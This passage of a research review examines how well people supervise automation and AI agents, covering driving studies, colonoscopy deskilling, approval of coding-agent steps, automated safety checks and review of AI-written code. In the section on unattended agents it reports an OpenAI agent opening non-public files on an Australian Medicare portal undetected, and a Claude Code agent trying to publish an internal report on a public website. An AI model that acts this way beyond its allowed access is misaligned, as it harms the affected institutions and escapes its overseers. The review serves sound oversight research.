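In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a trade-off that follows from Bainbridge's argument. More automation improves performance when the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls.

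The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by the same team, which pooled 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. A system counts as more automated if it does more within one of the four stages described at the start of this report, or if it takes over a later stage. For example, software that only marks suspicious areas on a woman's mammogram is less automated than software that chooses whether to recall her.

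The table shows the average correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome. A value of 1 would mean the outcome rose with every increase in automation, and −1 would mean it fell with every increase.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what the system is doing | 11 | −0.29 |
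| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

The first three results are statistically significant, and the workload result narrowly misses the usual threshold. These correlations show only the direction of the change, because the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and ignored how far apart they were. A plant manager couldn't use them to estimate how much longer an operator would take to recover from a breakdown.

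The loss seems to grow when automation moves from analysing information to choosing what to do. Across the six experiments that included this shift, the correlation was 0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. One possible reason is that people stay aware of a situation when they have to choose the actions themselves. The researchers therefore recommend that people who may have to take over keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

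The −0.90 figure is based on limited evidence. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the meta-analysis team had run both. Across all 18 experiments, most participants were students, and only three experiments used experts. NASA funded the meta-analysis.

### A dispute over nuclear operators

Results may differ for professional operators. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) analysed an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. More automation increased the crews' situation awareness and did not make them worse at handling failures. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect may not apply to complex work. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that complex systems differ in kind from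 simple ones, so researchers can't easily predict performance in one from experiments on the other.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment did not test the effect. The automation guided the crews through procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, and it kept working when parts of the plant failed, for example when a valve would not close. Automation that helps people manage faults and doesn't itself fail could easily improve their response.

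They also objected to the measure of awareness. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Each group had only eight crews, so the experiment could have missed a real loss of performance. The operators reported feeling less involved as automation increased, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

Most of these objections are convincing, but the experiment is still useful. A plant is much more likely to use automation to deal with faulty equipment than to lose the automation itself, and more automation did no visible harm when it was dealing with faulty equipment. Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect remains an open question in real workplaces.

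### Newer tests in simulated air traffic control

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) partly confirmed the effect. In the study, 204 students managed simulated air traffic and tried to keep aircraft from coming too close together. For half of the students, the automation highlighted aircraft that were at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether to move one. For the other half, the automation moved an aircraft by itself. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts.

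Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, but they resolved about as many of them. That delay would matter far more in a car than in airspace where controllers have minutes to act.

The students were also less likely to resolve a missed conflict after they reported a higher workload or more fatigue than usual. This complicates the idea that supervision fails because people have too little to do. Griffiths and colleagues could not replicate some findings from their earlier study, including that people responded more slowly after their trust in the automation increased. In the new experiment, higher trust went with more resolved conflicts.

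In a similar simulation with 192 participants, the automation failed only once. Unexpectedly, participants whose automation only highlighted possible conflicts missed this failure more often, by 42 percentage points, than those whose automation resolved conflicts by itself. They had probably come to search only the highlighted areas, like readers who overlook a cancer that the software left unmarked.

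Some participants had both kinds of automation. When the automatic resolution failed but the highlighting still worked, they noticed the failure 23.6 seconds faster than people who had only the automatic resolution. When both failed, more of them missed the failure. A second system can therefore help a supervisor notice that the first has failed, as long as the two don't fail together.

### Drivers who watch but don't act

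In cars with partial automation, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers who supervised a highly reliable system of this kind. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag on the road, which the driver had to steer or brake to avoid.

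Of the 76 drivers who received reminders or explicit instructions about the system's limits, 21 (28%) crashed. With so few drivers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and those who crashed were looking at the object they hit. They seem to have expected the car to avoid it.

This is different from vigilance decline, in which people stop paying attention. A camera that tracks where drivers look would not have detected a problem with these drivers. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) examined the whole drive for 54 of the participants and found three patterns of behaviour before the conflict that were associated with crashing. A car might use such patterns to identify drivers who have stopped expecting to intervene.

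The event was staged on a test track, and some drivers may have assumed that nothing dangerous could happen there. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* (2026) describes the research as an experiment at Volvo Cars, which has a commercial interest in automated driving. However, the result was unfavourable to such systems, so a bias in their favour is less of a concern.

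The wider literature on drivers' attention is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more often with partial automation, while others did not. Results on mental workload were also mixed.

A clear warning seems to help a great deal. In related test-track experiments, a self-driving car signalled drivers to take over before the same kind of event, and none of them crashed. But a car can give this warning only if it detects that it can't handle the situation, so drivers get no warning when the system misreads the road and keeps going.

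Bainbridge argues that manual takeover of an industrial process can be a reasonable plan if the operator has several minutes to work out what is happening. If a fault develops within seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't build a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argues, they should not build the process at all. Her advice also applies well to driving, where an obstacle that appears when the car ahead changes lanes leaves the driver only seconds to respond.

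### Crash records for supervised and driverless cars

Crash records also give little support to partial automation as a safety measure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation that car insurers fund, compared BMW and Nissan vehicles with and without partial automation. IIHS (2024) found no additional safety benefit, as did an earlier study of the same vehicles by its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute. The IIHS president compared partial automation to power windows and heated seats, which are conveniences rather than safety technology.

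The trade magazine F&I and Showroom reported that the vehicles in the study were 5 to 11 years old. IIHS accepted that newer systems might be more effective, though it thought the existing data probably gave an accurate picture. A finding of no benefit also doesn't mean that partial automation increases crashes, since it could prevent some and cause others.

Results are better when the roles are reversed and the person drives while the machine intervenes. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a study of Mazda vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023, in which features such as automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention reduced crashes. The benefits increased as Mazda combined and updated the features. The driver stays involved throughout, and the machine's monitoring for rare emergencies does not decline over time.

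Driverless services remove the person from moment-to-moment driving. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

These figures do not show how much of the difference comes from the arrangement itself, because other things differ too.

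| Comparison | Result | What else may differ | Who did the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial automation against the same models without it | No additional safety benefit | Which drivers buy it, where they use it, and whether it was on at the time of a crash | IIHS and its sister organisation, both funded by insurers |
| Driverless cars against human drivers | 68% fewer crashes per mile | Streets, weather, age and equipment of the cars, and how crashes are reported | IIHS |
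| Supervising drivers on a test track | 28% hit the object | A staged event after only 30 minutes | Researchers working with Volvo Cars |

Human drivers as a group include people who are drunk, tired or distracted, as the president of IIHS pointed out. That group is the right comparison for a city that wants to know what would happen if driverless cars replaced the current mix of drivers. It is less useful to a sober, careful driver with a new car that has automatic braking. The Mazda results suggest that such equipment prevents crashes by itself, so part of Waymo's advantage over the average car could come from its newer vehicles.

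Differences in reporting also weaken the comparison. Driverless companies report crashes to a federal monitoring system, which IIHS says needs improvement, while figures for human drivers depend largely on police records. Restricting the study to crashes that people typically report reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The results also cover only four cities, on what IIHS calls a limited scale, so they provide little evidence about driving in snow or on country roads.

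Waymo's system and the partial automation in older BMW and Nissan cars are different technologies, and none of these studies tested the same system on the same roads with and without a supervisor. The results therefore don't show that removing the supervising driver prevents 68% of crashes. They do show that a low crash rate is possible without a human supervisor, and that adding supervised automation doesn't guarantee one. Supervision can still expose the supervisor to blame, as it did after the fatal 2018 crash of an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, which a later section covers.

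### Do people lose the skill to take over?

The most direct medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can develop into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. The software advises the doctor, who is not supervising it, but the evidence is still relevant because a supervisor also has to perform well when the machine is not helping.

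Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four centres in Poland that introduced the AI software into routine practice. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

| Period | Colonoscopies without AI | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before AI was introduced | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
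| After AI was introduced | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, 39 more than they did. All 19 doctors were experienced. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Sánchez lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and changes in the mix of patients. The patient mix could be a particular problem once the software is available, because if doctors tended to use it for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have fewer adenomas to find, even if the doctors were as skilled as before. Statistical adjustment helps only with differences that the researchers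 measured.

Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully when the software was off, because they had become used to waiting for it to mark a growth. This explanation is plausible because three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over years, but the study did not test it. A reminder or a few examinations without AI might correct such a habit, while doctors who had lost skill would need retraining.

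No direct replication had appeared by the summer of 2026. Sánchez searched four databases, most recently in August, and found no other eligible study that measured unassisted performance after doctors had used AI. He treats the result as an early signal and cautions that it doesn't show a lasting loss or a similar effect in other specialties.

Whether such a loss would outweigh the benefits depends on how often doctors work without the software. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. If using AI adds between 9 and 14 percentage points, and working without it after exposure lowers the rate by 6, overall detection would improve once doctors used it in more than about 30% to 40% of examinations. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different hospitals. Most of the additional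 adenomas in the first trial were small, and neither trial measured whether patients developed fewer cancers.

The calculation is less reassuring for jobs in which people take over only in emergencies. An airline pilot may fly manually for only a small part of each flight, but everyone's survival can depend on it. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* cites Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The automatic flight system handed control to the crew after receiving faulty airspeed readings, and the aircraft then stalled.

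The paper treats the crash as an example of pilots losing skills through automation. But according to the passage it quotes from the accident report, the pilots had no training in manual handling at high altitude. They couldn't have lost a skill they had never learned. The crash is therefore better evidence for Bainbridge's point about training than for her point about fading skills.

The aviation industry has responded to both problems. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, warns that continuous use of automation can weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly, and guidelines recommend regular manual flying. Pilots can also practise in a simulator without putting passengers at risk. Hospitals could schedule some examinations without AI to keep doctors in practice, but doctors might be more likely to miss an adenoma in those patients.

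Missing skills are harder to detect in people who have always worked with AI. The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas without help, so the researchers could compare them with their earlier performance. A trainee who learns with the software on has no such record, and a before-and-after study would find no decline even if the trainee had never learned to work without it.

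## Can people check the work of AI agents?

People catch some of an AI agent's mistakes but miss many that cause no visible failure. In three experiments from 2026, they caught between 14% and 54% of mistakes of this kind. People often feel confident after checking, despite the mistakes they miss. Agents can also produce work faster than people can read it.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands on a computer. Most of the AI systems in earlier sections gave one answer per case, but an agent comparing ticket prices might open 20 web pages and write a short program. A mistake at any step can carry through to the result. People can check this work in three main ways.

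| Configuration | What the person sees | Errors that can slip by |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | The next command, before the agent runs it | A dangerous command among many routine ones, or steps that look harmless separately but add up to a wrong result |
| Review of finished work | The result, often with test results and a record of the steps | A wrong assumption behind a plausible result, or harm that the agent did along the way |
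| Unattended running with alerts | Nothing, unless an automated check raises an alert | Anything the check doesn't flag |

### Approving one step at a time

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, the company changed the default for most subscribers to a mode in which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews each action. The data in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) are self-reported, and Anthropic published them to justify this change.

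Users approved 97% of requests to run a single step but rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. The high approval rate for steps doesn't prove that users weren't paying attention, because most steps are probably safe. If 1 step in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of steps.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Each tester worked with the agent in a test environment, and at some point a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. This fall resembles the vigilance decline described in the previous section.

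The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed (about 5%). Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would therefore have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the check alone.

The testers had no projects of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also doesn't say how many safe commands the check blocked in this experiment. That number matters because a check could catch every dangerous command by blocking all commands, which would make it useless.

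Many users stop approving individual steps as they gain experience. Blockchain News reports figures from an earlier Anthropic analysis, also self-reported, in which new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

Users who don't approve each step may be watching for signs of trouble instead of checking every command. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they interrupt more when something seems unusual. But some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals, because users who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing, while those who have turned approvals off can only interrupt. The figures also don't measure how many mistakes users caught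 either way.

### Finished code that looks right

People who review finished work have fewer decisions to make, but they have to work out for themselves where a mistake might be. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a defect that the tests didn't detect. The researchers told participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

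Participants readily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants checked the code beyond running the required tests, for example by inspecting it or trying their own inputs. The table shows how far they got in the 43 tasks where the defect remained.

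| What the participant did | Defects left in the code |
|---|---:|
| Relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one that would reveal the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent wrote code to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Asking the agent to check its code might not expose this mistake, and a test with a cancelled charge might not either. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the code would return the full charge instead of zero. Participants had to recognize refunds as a risk before they could choose a useful test.

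People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide to whether they had found a defect than their confidence was. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points more thorough for the one they fixed. Participants also spent almost twice as long on tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), although some of that time must have gone into fixing it.

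After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but the checks were more likely to reveal the defect, and participants were better at recognising it. Their confidence hardly changed.

A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive.

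Programming skill seems to help. Six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no apparent difference.

The study had no condition in which people wrote the code alone, so it can't show whether the agent increased the number of defects in the final code. Detection rates also varied by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The tasks were short, and a third of them contained a silent defect. Defects in a large project may be rarer and harder to trace, so reviewers could catch a smaller share of them.

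### Long records of what the agent did

An agent usually leaves a trace, a record of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies for Microsoft Research that tested how well people use traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the opening study, participants gave a web-browsing agent three tasks, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed the estimate, and none of them got the right answer. In another task, a participant believed a statement in the trace that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart contained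 only two.

Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary in the next study. Participants recognised 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so participants may have done worse with the flowchart because its tasks were harder.

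Participants who accepted a wrong result often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. But a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out every step correctly. For example, an agent may visit the right website and then copy the wrong price.

For the last study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions and linked each item to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four results with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the results were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

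| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct judgements (of 48) | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong results caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Right results accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1% with the new display, a difference of two judgements (g = 0.18, 95% interval −0.52 to 0.94). Both extra correct judgements were acceptances of right results, so participants caught no more of the agent's mistakes. They caught mistakes faster, but the interval for that difference also includes zero. They were more confident about the 11 wrong results they accepted.

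The design of the display may explain some of this confidence. It put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's trace recorded as met, even if the trace was wrong. Reviewers who relied on the ticks were therefore checking the agent's result against the agent's own record of it.

Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid part of the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Several participants said they would not make that much effort in everyday use, so people might miss more errors with either display outside a laboratory.

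### More code than people can review

A reviewer who can catch every mistake in one piece of work may not have time to check the next. This is becoming a practical problem in software development. According to Anthropic, the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where developers share code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

Developers usually propose a change to shared code in a pull request, which a colleague reviews before anyone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests by the end of the study.

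| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times as many) |
| All pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

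The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also tripled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. People also reviewed more pull requests, but most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before.

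Despite this, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted (undid) an earlier change stayed about the same. The company can't conclude from these figures that the lost review was unnecessary, because the merge rate is weak evidence of quality when approval has become easier to get, and defects can increase without a rise in reverts.

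A revert happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a change and decides to undo it. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes contain a defect.

| Per 1,000 changes | Careful review | Light review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Changes with a defect | 50 | 50 |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 30 | 10 |
| Defects that reach the product | 20 | 40 |
| Reverts | 10 | 10 |

In this example, light review lets twice as many defects reach the product, but the revert rate is the same because developers revert only a quarter of the defective changes instead of half. They might revert a smaller share if fewer people know the code well enough to trace a problem, or if developers ask an agent for a quick repair instead of undoing the change. Some defects, including code that is hard to maintain, may not cause trouble until long after the study period.

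He and colleagues found mixed evidence of other problems. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. But bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold, and the data don't show whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones. The AI-written code may also have been good enough to need less review. The results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they can't show that review still catches the defects it used to.

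The company had no limits on its spending on AI tools, which is unusual, so other companies may see a smaller increase in volume. Its reviewers seem to have had less attention to give to all the code, and don't seem to have ignored code because AI had written it. Among pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

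Data from other projects partly support this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyzed 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than others. The typical gap was 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated it, which suggests that a few very active contributors accounted for the gap. Among people who operate fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Human comments per 1,000 lines of code declined for every kind of change, including changes with no sign of AI use.

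Studies of open-source projects conflict on how much review code written with AI receives. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents attracted more comments on average than those from people, although developers merged them faster. Comment counts can overstate human attention if they include comments from automated reviewers, which wrote about half of all comments at the company that He and colleagues studied.

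### When nobody is watching

Companies can work around the shortage of reviewers by letting agents run unattended, with software that checks their actions and alerts a person when something looks wrong. When the check blocks an action in Claude Code's automatic mode, the agent usually looks for a safer route. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. The check stopped it and asked the user what to do.

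Anthropic reports that automatic mode did less damage in practice than manual approval of each step. The company asked an AI model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Users chose their own mode, so they may have used the two for different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

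An alert helps only if the software detects the problem. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents the government released to parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the agent opened the files |
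|---|---|---:|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the problem | 88 |

Some reports date the incident to 18 June because it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

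Nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed the agent hacking an Australian government health portal as it happened. The company found the hack later, during a review that followed a separate incident in July and covered billions of training and test runs. The government's systems also failed to detect it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

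OpenAI already knew about the incident during the 29 days between recording it and sending its email, so this delay had a different cause. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI explained that it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account. OpenAI said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

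This case shows how little control a person has when detection depends on a later search of the records. Even if OpenAI had told the government on the day it recorded the incident, the warning would have come almost eight weeks after the agent opened the files. A single case can't show how often agents do similar things undetected.

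## What helps reviewers find more errors?

Reviewers find more errors when the AI's output is quick to check, and several people who judge an answer separately are usually more accurate than one. Warnings and bonuses work in some experiments but not others. Many remedies make people more suspicious of the AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones.

A good remedy raises the correction rate without raising the false override rate. Telling reviewers to reject more answers would raise both rates, which can easily increase total errors when the AI is usually right.

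### The effort of correcting and the reviewer's attitude

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves. Each worker compared ten figures with the original tables. The results cover the last seven, four of which were wrong.

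Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type the right one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and missed more of the wrong figures, but they rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. This difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as age and time spent on the task.

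Beck and colleagues see the drop in corrections as a problem and suggest having one group look for errors and another correct them. This would probably help an organisation that wants to catch as many of the AI's mistakes as possible, but it could be the wrong choice for one that wants the fewest errors overall. Having to type the right figure did not reduce accuracy even though most of the AI's figures were wrong, so it must have lowered the false override rate by more percentage points than the correction rate. With an AI that is usually right, the same change in the two rates would reduce total errors. False overrides may have fallen because people who have to find the right figure sometimes discover that the AI had already given it.

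The share of mistakes that participants caught depended much more on the type of mistake than on the typing. Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the mistakes that they had to understand the reporting rules to spot. On one table, the AI's figure was right for a technical reason that few participants knew, and only 21% accepted it.

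A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, and extra effort can't replace knowledge a reviewer lacks. Whether the first three figures were right or wrong also made no difference.

The best predictor of performance was participants' attitude to AI, which 1,230 of them had described in a survey a week earlier. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more mistakes and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Their advantage as reviewers could therefore depend on how many of the figures were wrong.

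An experiment with many AI mistakes can favour reviewers who would do worse in ordinary work. Suppose, with invented rates, that a sceptic corrects 75% of the AI's wrong answers and rejects 40% of its right ones, while an enthusiast corrects 60% and rejects 30%. On the seven figures in the experiment, the sceptic would average 4.8 right and the enthusiast 4.5. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the sceptic would get about 62 of 100 answers right and the enthusiast 69.

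### Warnings about AI mistakes

A warning is easy to add, and in some experiments it makes people more careful without making them reject good advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which students or online workers diagnosed an invented disease from images of tissue. Each image contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 images and was wrong on 10 of them, always those with a particular mix of cells. The participants then diagnosed 25 more images without AI.

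The table shows how often participants misdiagnosed the kind of image that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| Experiment | What participants received | Errors with the AI on | Errors afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 (175 people) | AI advice, no information about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | AI advice, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
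| 1 | AI advice, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI advice, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | AI advice, general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI advice, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | AI advice, general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI advice at any point | 4% | 6% |

The warnings reduced errors in the first two experiments, and warned participants did about as well as unwarned participants on images where the AI was right. The warnings therefore raised the correction rate without visibly increasing false overrides. But in the third experiment, the same general warning made almost no difference while the AI was on.

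Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the AI's error rate instead of its accuracy. Their evidence is weak because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. Only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group given no information, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted images.

The third experiment also clearly demonstrates automation bias. People without AI advice almost never misdiagnosed these images, so difficulty can't explain why those with it did so about a third of the time. Participants followed much of the AI's wrong advice even though they knew it made mistakes. More than 80% of those with AI advice said they had noticed some, and on average they estimated that it was wrong about 20% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%.

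Some participants also kept making the same mistake as the AI after it was switched off. Unwarned participants then misdiagnosed 24% of these images, compared with 6% for participants who had never received the AI's advice. Those who had used the AI were also more likely to follow its pattern on new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer.

The warning may have reduced this effect, but the evidence is inconclusive because the warned group's error rate of 15% was not significantly different from either of the other groups' rates. If the effect also occurs in real jobs, a hospital can't get a fully independent check on an AI system just by hiding its answers from people who already use it every day.

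### Explanations that make checking easier

An explanation can lead people to accept a wrong answer because it makes the AI seem competent. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people relied too much on ChatGPT's explanations when they checked facts. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) cites similar results from other tasks, where explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong.

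Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will skip the check and accept the answer. An explanation should therefore help only when it makes checking much easier than working alone.

Researchers asked 731 online workers to choose the correct exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the suggested exit was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so participants could find the mistake by following the path.

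On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, people accepted fewer wrong exits with the highlighted path and were more accurate overall. Describing the path in words ("left, up, right") did not help, because checking it against the maze was slow. When the researchers coloured the part of the path beyond the wall blue, nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version.

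In the maze task, people also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the greenhouse gas experiment and the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, however, bonuses for accuracy had no significant effect. A reward for every correct answer may motivate people more than a small chance of a prize. The maze task also required patience but no special knowledge, so people who tried harder could do better.

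These experiments mainly measured how often people accepted wrong answers, not how often they rejected right ones. The higher accuracy on large mazes makes it unlikely that people rejected many more right answers. A more serious limitation is that the researchers designed the explanation for every wrong answer to contain a visible mistake. A language model can support a false claim with reasoning that has no obvious flaw.

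### Showing the evidence instead of the verdict

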